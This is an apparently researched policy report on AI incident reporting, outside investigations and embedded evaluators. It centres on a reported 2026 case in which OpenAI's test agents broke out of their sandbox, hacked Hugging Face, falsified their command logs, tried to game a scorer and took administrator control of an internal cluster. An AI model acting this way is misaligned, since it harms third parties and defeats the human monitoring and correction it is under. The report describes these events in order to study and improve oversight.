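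Even a large number of near misses can fail to prompt action. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years, and much closer in 85 of those cases. This information existed before the collision, but the FAA had not acted on it.

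Protecting identities would be harder in a similar scheme for AI. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, and an account of a thousand agents sharing a message board might identify the developer even without naming it. But AI developers could easily copy one feature of aviation's scheme, which is that pilots can report without their airline's permission. An OpenAI engineer worried by the alert of 27 June had no equivalent body to write to.

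### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when developers train and evaluate agents. Members of a NIST consortium gave feedback on the text, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to change the term. The new term covers the same technologies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

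The agencies define a *control incident* as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or keep humans in control. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. An incident can be both kinds, as the one at Hugging Face was. National Law Review gives examples from outside computer security, such as an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery when it shouldn't.

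This definition does not require harm. OpenAI's agents broke its rules by reaching the internet on 26 May, which was arguably a control incident, although SB 53 did not cover it. If a firewall had stopped them, it would have been a near miss.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take the action. In a *prompt injection*, for example, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. If the agent follows them and steals a password, the agencies do not treat its own conduct as the primary cause. The distinction affects the repair, because a developer can filter out hostile text but may have to change the training of a model that steals passwords unprompted. The July attack on Hugging Face was uninstructed because OpenAI had told its agents to hack practice targets, not Hugging Face.

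In TechRadar, a Mitiga executive criticised the practices because they exclude prompt injection and are aimed at developers and evaluators, not the organisations that agents attack. He is right that the cause makes little difference to the owner of a damaged server. A developer may also need weeks to establish the cause, so it should warn the owner before deciding whether the agent was following someone's instructions.

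The ten practices fall into five stages:

- *Prepare*: give agents only the access they need, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect them to find any mistakes in the set-up. Senior leaders should accept the risk before a run starts or resumes.
- *Detect*: monitor the agents' reasoning and actions as well as the computers and network they use. Plant decoys that only an escaped agent would touch, and test whether agents can interfere with the monitors.
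- *Respond*: preserve the evidence, shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials that the agents obtained.
- *Recover*: rebuild from versions known to be clean, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.
- *Report*: tell the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

If OpenAI had replayed the early July breach before resuming its cyber evaluations, it might have found that its controls were still too weak.

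Recovery requires more care when an incident happens during training. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor spots misconduct, the model may learn to continue the misconduct in ways the monitor misses. The agencies therefore ask for recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

Developers should keep the model weights, intermediate versions, test environment, and sandbox and network logs that an investigation needs. They should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped records of the agents' reasoning and tool use. The agencies include actions that the controls rejected in these records, which matters because a blocked attempt may be the only trace of a near miss. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that cross-checks them should come from a different family than the one under investigation.

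Records of prompts and outputs can contain passwords and private data. According to MeriTalk, participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that preserving these records for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them.

Developers should first tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, even if those systems were only a route to another target. They should give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts. Developers should also meet any legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want public disclosure, where appropriate, as early as is feasible, but developers can interpret "feasible" loosely.

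### The White House's demand

On 9 October, a week before the agencies published their voluntary practices, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. President Trump had just set up the task force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its statement followed Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications and the false police tip. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the Force did not explain how it would check compliance or punish violations.

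The Force also expected Anthropic to compensate those affected and companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The Force warned that it would not tolerate late reports. Other developers could conclude that reporting a minor incident leads to public demands and possibly police involvement, while hiding it has no consequences unless someone finds out.

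At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. Hoefer writes that the Force is looking at a wider range of events than the three agencies are, including hacks of AI companies and *jailbreaks*, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In early November he said the government was still building its reporting system.

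NIST's 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among its areas for future work, but MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines. A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report a security incident within 72 hours.

### Candour and liability

As Hoefer warned, a candid report can help plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as other developers. The October practices make this conflict worse because, according to a National Law Review article, they will probably become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A developer may then look careless in court for ignoring them, even though following them means preserving evidence of its own mistakes.

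Those lawyers advise companies to have counsel direct their investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege can keep some of the findings out of court. A company can lose that protection by showing the findings to outsiders, so legal advice may discourage it from sharing the analysis that would help another developer most.

Legislators could encourage companies to report candidly by reducing the penalty for a company that does, barring the report's use as evidence in court, or sending the report to a body that can't punish the company.

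Under a safe harbour, a developer that reports early would face a lower penalty or none. The US Justice Department makes a similar offer to members of price-fixing cartels. The first company to confess can escape criminal prosecution if it reports promptly and tries to compensate its victims.

*Confidentiality* limits who can use the report. Under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a plaintiff can't use a company's report to CISA as evidence in court, but can still demand the underlying logs. Similar protection for AI developers would still let victims prove their case from the original records. The public would learn less, though, unless the agency published its own summary.

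Aviation's remedy was to separate reporting from enforcement by moving the reports to NASA. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, draws a related distinction between continuous sharing for collective learning and formal notice to a government authority. The centre at NIST would suit the first purpose because NIST doesn't fine AI companies. But the Force has asked for reports, compensation and cooperation with prosecutors together, so companies may doubt that what they tell one part of the government will stay there.

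Separating report collection from regulation also has a drawback. NASA, which collects aviation safety reports, has no authority over airlines and depends on the FAA to act on what it finds. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) recommends that the government bodies receiving reports have the legal authority to respond, as well as technical skill, good security and independence. It also proposes a different incentive for developers to report, in which only those that contribute information about risks would receive it from the others. This incentive doesn't weaken anyone's legal claims, but a developer could still contribute only its least embarrassing cases.

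The main objection to all these protections is that they can turn into immunity. The FAA lets airlines, as well as pilots, avoid fines by disclosing their violations and fixing them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. According to the FAA, the airline then flew those aircraft on another 1,451 flights over nine days, and six of the aircraft were later found to have cracks. An FAA supervisor had allowed the flights to continue. The case led to a congressional hearing after two inspectors spoke out, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

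The supervisor accepted the disclosure in place of a repair. To prevent this, AI developers should lose safe-harbour protection if they continue a run without fixing the fault they reported, or if they leave important facts out of the report. The safe harbour should also leave victims free to claim compensation. Under these terms, OpenAI could have earned protection by reporting the internet access of 26 May and fixing the fault, but would have lost that protection by letting agents continue under the same weak controls.

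### What GovAI recommended

GovAI's 18 September policy brief makes seven recommendations, including a trial of safe harbours. It points out that EU rules do not require outside investigation of incidents or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The October practices at least partly address five of the recommendations, but only as voluntary steps.

| GovAI's recommendation | The October practices |
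|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Partly: they define near misses and ask developers to share them voluntarily |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Mostly: they focus on training and evaluation, and may apply to deployers |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Partly: they recommend outside auditors |
| Make agents easier to attribute to their operators | Not one of the ten practices |
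| Specify what data developers must preserve | Closest match: they list the evidence, but nobody has to keep it |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | No: voluntary guidance can't grant legal protection |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Partly: they ask for verified repairs and shared lessons, but no regulator follows up |

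A trial of safe harbours would need a legislature or a regulator with power over penalties. It would be easiest to start with near misses, because they harm nobody, so protecting a developer that reports one does not deprive any victim of compensation.

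## Investigation after an incident

Even a prompt and candid report gives only the developer's version of events. To check it, someone outside the company has to read the records and question the staff. METR and Redwood Research did this for the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and decided which events they could examine.

### The terms of the inquiry

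OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on 29 July, nine days after the company recognised its own agents in the attack. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, so they spent six days on site. They could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express.

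METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, which Wijk and colleagues valued at about $400,000. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered. It started on 26 June, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator-level access to the server that later hosted the agents' message board, and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

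The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had cut anything important without a note in the text. They wrote that it had not. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version and withheld the rest, citing intellectual property. It also removed some information about how it had trained the main model.

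The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR needs good relations with developers to get access, and the team worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They admitted that these concerns had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

### Three visits, three pictures

Before their first visit, the investigators thought that perhaps three models were involved, Cotra said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

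OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This search can miss agents that planned the work or gave advice. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six.

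Six out of 15 messages is 40 percent, but the sample is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 64 percent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25 percent of them, which narrows the interval to about 20 to 30 percent. Because the search missed some matches, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30 percent, which means the investigators had been studying the attack with about two thirds of the activity missing.

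On 3 August they had asked for broader data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take much longer. After the check, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. By the same test, the agents in this larger collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

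| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown | Far more agents had taken part than expected |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Agents gave one another orders and vetoes, but this might have been play-acting |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | Hundreds of agents had worked together on large projects, and the attack grew out of one of them |

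If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, the public report would have missed most of the organisation behind the attack. The investigators discovered the gap because the message board gave them a separate list to sample from. If agents in another incident leave no such list, investigators would find it much harder to tell whether a company had handed over a third of the evidence or nearly all of it.

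### AI analysts that believed the agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, which average about three quarters of an English word each. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only a million tokens, the set would contain nearly a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 20 years to finish.

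The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts and picked out passages for people to check. As at Hugging Face, the model's safeguards initially hindered the investigation. OpenAI then switched them off for the team.

These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as a temporary diagnostic. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have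 overstated how worrying the behaviour was, partly because other agents had approved the change.

Wijk called the analysts "very credulous". GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were relying on a model to report on its own conduct. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. The federal practices of October recommend using a second model from a different developer for such checks, which would have reduced this risk. The investigators would still have needed AI, because people could not have read enough in six days.

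At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, also contained false entries, because agents had found ways to make the record show one command while they ran another. The false entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents had not altered their written reasoning, so a reader could see an agent plan a fake entry and then see a result that made no sense, but a more careful fake would be harder to spot.

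The copy of the message board was also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had taken control of the computers that hosted the board and could have edited its messages. The investigators thought this unlikely, since they had seen agents try to delete messages but never succeed. These weaknesses hardly affect the main account, which thousands of messages and transcripts support. They matter more for claims that something did not happen, such as the finding that no agent managed to rewrite its earlier record.

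### What the agents were after

ExploitGym's instructions told agents to attack each practice program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved this way. Within four hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it.

The agents could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents spent days trying to fool one that did not exist. Most of those that gave a reason for attacking Hugging Face wanted to learn how the check worked. Others were looking for answers to their own tasks, or for passwords and computers that the group could use.

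Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on the scorer, which comes from large projects that left messages all over the board. A few serious attempts to deceive OpenAI's staff could easily have escaped analysts that were inclined to excuse the agents.

The agents observed some limits, but inconsistently. During a campaign that relied on stolen credentials, one agent proposed emailing researchers to ask for access to private datasets. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating real people, and the first agent obeyed.

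The team could not establish why the agents joined in so readily. An OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained agents to work together in some settings, which might explain it, but the agreement did not allow the team to study training.

### What OpenAI's own report added

The investigation's scope also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and whether the company's response and planned repairs were adequate. It did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

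OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It was 38 pages long, compared with 91 for the report by METR and Redwood, but it covered the full two months of the incident. OpenAI called the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

The podcast's most important additions cover events before and after the dates that the outside team could study. Cotra said OpenAI had found that some training runs rewarded agents for attacking infrastructure or trying to leave their sandboxes. Agents also appeared to have improvised message boards during training, and might have been rewarded for that too. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrative access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. Some of them ran on a different model, found the messages that earlier agents had left, and completed a project at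 which those agents had failed. Cotra said she did not know what else the agents could have done with that access.

OpenAI is the public's only source for all of this. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before it came out and were not allowed to check its claims as part of their inquiry. OpenAI used some of their findings, so where the two reports agree about the attack itself, one does not always independently confirm the other.

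### Criticism of the terms

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Greenblatt's own organisation, Redwood Research, was one of the sharpest critics. He told the New York Times that the outside inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the takeover of OpenAI's own systems was better evidence of how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

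Senators raised similar objections. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) accused the company of limiting independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. He also cited an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while" at the company. The investigators could not examine whether there was such a wider pattern. Senator Josh Hawley complained about the limits on the outside team when he opened his own investigation, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*.

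OpenAI responded that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration "an important precedent" and promised to use what it had learned to better support later investigations. The investigators also partly defended the company, saying that it had answered their questions, raised the limits on their use of its models and shared far more data than it had at first, while its own inquiry was continuing.

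OpenAI did not have to let anyone in, and the third visit greatly improved the report. But the company could have refused that visit, and nobody could have overruled it. It was also free to leave out the week in which agents took over part of its own network. METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents also depended on the developer's consent. In October, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reported that the work was under way and that companies still had considerable control over what outsiders could see and publish.

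### METR's plan for finding root causes

METR had proposed a more ambitious kind of inquiry in July, shortly before its researchers went to OpenAI, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would log every incident in which agents clearly act against the intentions of the people in charge, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

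The first set of questions concerns what happened. It resembles the list that OpenAI accepted, and also includes which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have gone further in other conditions. The second set concerns the cause: whether particular training runs rewarded this behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause or only this symptom.

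To answer these questions, investigators would need to test how often the same models misbehave in similar situations. They would also search the training records for earlier cases. The most demanding method is *ablation*, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train again and compare the results. For example, they could leave out the runs in which agents used improvised message boards, then give the new model impossible tasks. If its agents still built message boards, those runs were probably not the main cause.

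| What METR asks for | What the Hugging Face inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model in the incident | GPT-5.6 Sol; OpenAI had shut down the research model that ran about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | None; training was out of scope |
| Ablation, for the most thorough inquiries | None |
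| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a full inquiry would take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. The Hugging Face inquiry was a good example of a narrower one. It established what the agents did and, for the most part, what they were trying to achieve. But nobody outside OpenAI has checked why its training produced agents that would behave this way, or whether its repairs will stop future agents from doing the same.

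### A public investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body to investigate AI incidents. They argued in The Guardian, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, talk to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records.

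The equivalent for AI would open an investigation only when an incident met a clear trigger, and the investigation would have to be limited to that incident. Congress could protect some confidential information and give one agency priority, so that agencies did not duplicate each other's work. After the July attack, OpenAI faced scrutiny from state attorneys general, two senators and the European Commission, among others.

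An investigation would need a higher threshold than a report. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If each inquiry used $400,000 worth of computing, the computing alone would cost more than $32 million. Most incidents are much simpler than the July attack and would cost less to investigate, but many would still not justify the effort. One possible threshold is that agents gain administrator-level control of another organisation's systems or the developer's own. Including the developer's own systems would cover the events of 13 to 19 July, which hurt nobody outside OpenAI but which Shlegeris considers more important than the break-in.

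Developers should have a duty to preserve evidence as soon as they discover such an incident. In July, OpenAI made its copy of the message board the day after agents had taken over the computers that hosted it, and the attorneys general did not tell the company to keep its records until 4 August. Preserving evidence is in some ways easier with AI than with aircraft, since a company can hand over an exact copy of its logs and then go on with repairs. The model is also evidence. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so an agency with a subpoena could perhaps have required the company to run it again in isolation.

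The investigator should not also be the body that punishes, for the same reason that pilots send their reports to NASA instead of the FAA. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley argued at a hearing on 30 September that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. If Congress agreed, it would need to keep the investigator's conclusions out of product liability lawsuits, or engineers would say as little as they could. Congress should also let the investigator decide what to publish, a decision that OpenAI controlled in August.

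### Where the comparison with transport fails

An airliner crash is obvious, but the operator of an AI agent can learn of an incident after everyone else. Even an agency with strong powers could not investigate incidents that nobody discovers or reports. Patel, who interviewed Cotra for the podcast, asked whether outsiders would ever have learned of the agents inside OpenAI if the agents had not also attacked another company. The agency would therefore depend on the reporting laws, which mostly do not yet cover such cases.

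Researchers can run the same model on the same task repeatedly, change one condition and measure the difference. This makes root causes easier to test in AI than in many accidents, such as plane crashes, that cannot be repeated. However, investigators can only do this if they can use the model and not just read transcripts.

Finding qualified people may be the most serious practical problem. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A government agency would compete for the same people, probably at lower pay than AI companies offer. It could hire METR or a similar group for each case, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and the subpoena would make that group less dependent on the developer's goodwill. A permanent body could also prepare its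 tools in advance. The team at OpenAI spent much of its limited time finding out how the company had assembled the data, and had to work out when each action happened because the transcripts did not record it.

Companies will object that an investigator would see trade secrets, because a root-cause inquiry has to examine training methods, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replied in the New York Times that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is persuasive on access, since an investigator can read a training record without publishing it. Publication is harder, because other developers would learn little from a report that withheld the cause. The agency could share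 the technical findings with them in confidence, much as the Frontier Model Forum proposes for biological tests.

Investigations can also be too slow. The METR and Redwood report came out quickly, 44 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out, but by then many agents at OpenAI already ran on a newer model. A root-cause inquiry that took six months might explain a system that its developer no longer used, though the explanation would still be useful if the developer trained the next model the same way. A public investigator could publish the basic facts first and keep working on the cause, as METR proposes, but it would need the authority to publish before it was certain of everything.

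## Outside evaluators and auditors inside the laboratory

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Outside investigators reached OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators already at OpenAI could have asked about the May and June warnings before the attack happened.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September 2026 and committed his company to them. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day. Anthropic compares the idea to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, while an AI developer admits evaluators voluntarily and can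 end the arrangement.

### Seven questions to ask about a review

The value of a review depends heavily on terms that the two sides settle before it starts:

1. *Who chooses the reviewers?* A developer that picks them can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it.
2. *Who pays, and what else could the reviewers lose?* A reviewer who refuses money may still need the developer's permission to come back.
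3. *What can they see?* Testing a model shows what it does, but reviewers need the training data and code to find out why. They also need to talk to staff, who know which records to ask for.
4. *How long do they stay?* A visitor sees the company at one moment and may miss what changes afterwards.
5. *Who can remove text from the public report, and on what grounds?*
6. *Can the reviewers reveal that something is missing, and object?* If they can't, a reader may mistake a censored report for a complete one.
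7. *Who has to act on the findings?*

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI first tried this kind of access on a small scale. From 21 July, the day it announced its role in the attack, until 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied by someone from the company and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and security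 controls.

The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

METR and Redwood intended the pilot to show how deep access could work in practice, not to give the public a full picture of OpenAI's monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. They expected later evaluations to be more open. Earlier in the year, one METR employee had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and had also found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In both cases, one or two outsiders found faults within three weeks that the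 developer had apparently overlooked.

Such findings become outdated quickly. The researchers assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, but the company was expanding it while they worked, and the public summary came out 93 days after that date.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR stronger terms in October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted text.

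Evaluators still have no access to customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged information. If a company has lawyers direct its investigation of an accident, privilege could keep evaluators from seeing its frankest account of what went wrong.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says it escalates security alerts that remain unresolved for 12 hours. Embedding evaluators reduces the risk of theft, because the records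 can stay on the developer's own machines, but the evaluators could still take what they learned to a rival.

Anthropic groups its outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.

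Anthropic also plans to use Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. By Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A harsh report from Faculty could endanger business worth much more to Accenture than the evaluation.

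Google's known commitments are looser. In the spring it gave METR access to internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, and in September it signed a White House accord on independent evaluation.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors with different tasks:

- *Apollo Research* studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. A team of six will spend four months examining whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
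- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. The two sides have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover monitoring.
- *Transluce* will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks from early December, and both sides intend a longer assessment in early 2027.
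- *Goodfire* develops tools for examining the internal workings of models. It will use them to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire is more like a contractor than a reviewer, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

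The table applies the seven questions to the four arrangements with the most detailed public terms. A dash means none of the accounts above gives the answer.

| | OpenAI's summer pilot | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 2 people | 6 people | 6 people | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none | – | None; OpenAI covers computing |
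| Material | Code and documents on monitoring | Most internal systems | Agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Staff | Some technical staff | Staff encouraged to talk | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Selected researchers |
| Length | 3 weeks | – | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Redactions | Sensitive information | Narrow categories | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Any non-public information |
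| Can reviewers reveal redactions? | No | Yes, and dispute them | Yes, and explain their effect | Yes, if they affected the conclusions |
| Who must act? | – | – | – | A board committee gets the full findings, with no stated duty to act |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who helped find the agents' message board on the German wiki, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the company's internal messaging tool, where messages record what people thought at the time.

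OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. These grounds are reasonable, but OpenAI decides when they apply.

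A further condition is that Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had ignored an alert, for example, and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. The condition protects OpenAI from rumours and is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, but readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

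The harshest critics include three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. OpenAI reportedly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi warned that the firings could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms that the assessors published support their main complaint.

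Mother Jones argued that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the investigation examines. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI. It also quoted METR's October standard, which says outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

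These limits could have kept outside assessors from studying the July attack or publishing what they found. METR's assessment covers a training run, not an evaluation such as ExploitGym. Transluce can read transcripts from past evaluations, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and such a model ran most of the agents in the attack. Apollo could have studied the attack if OpenAI had agreed to include that model and the weeks of the attack. An assessor might still have alerted OpenAI privately, which would have helped Hugging Face even if the public had learned nothing.

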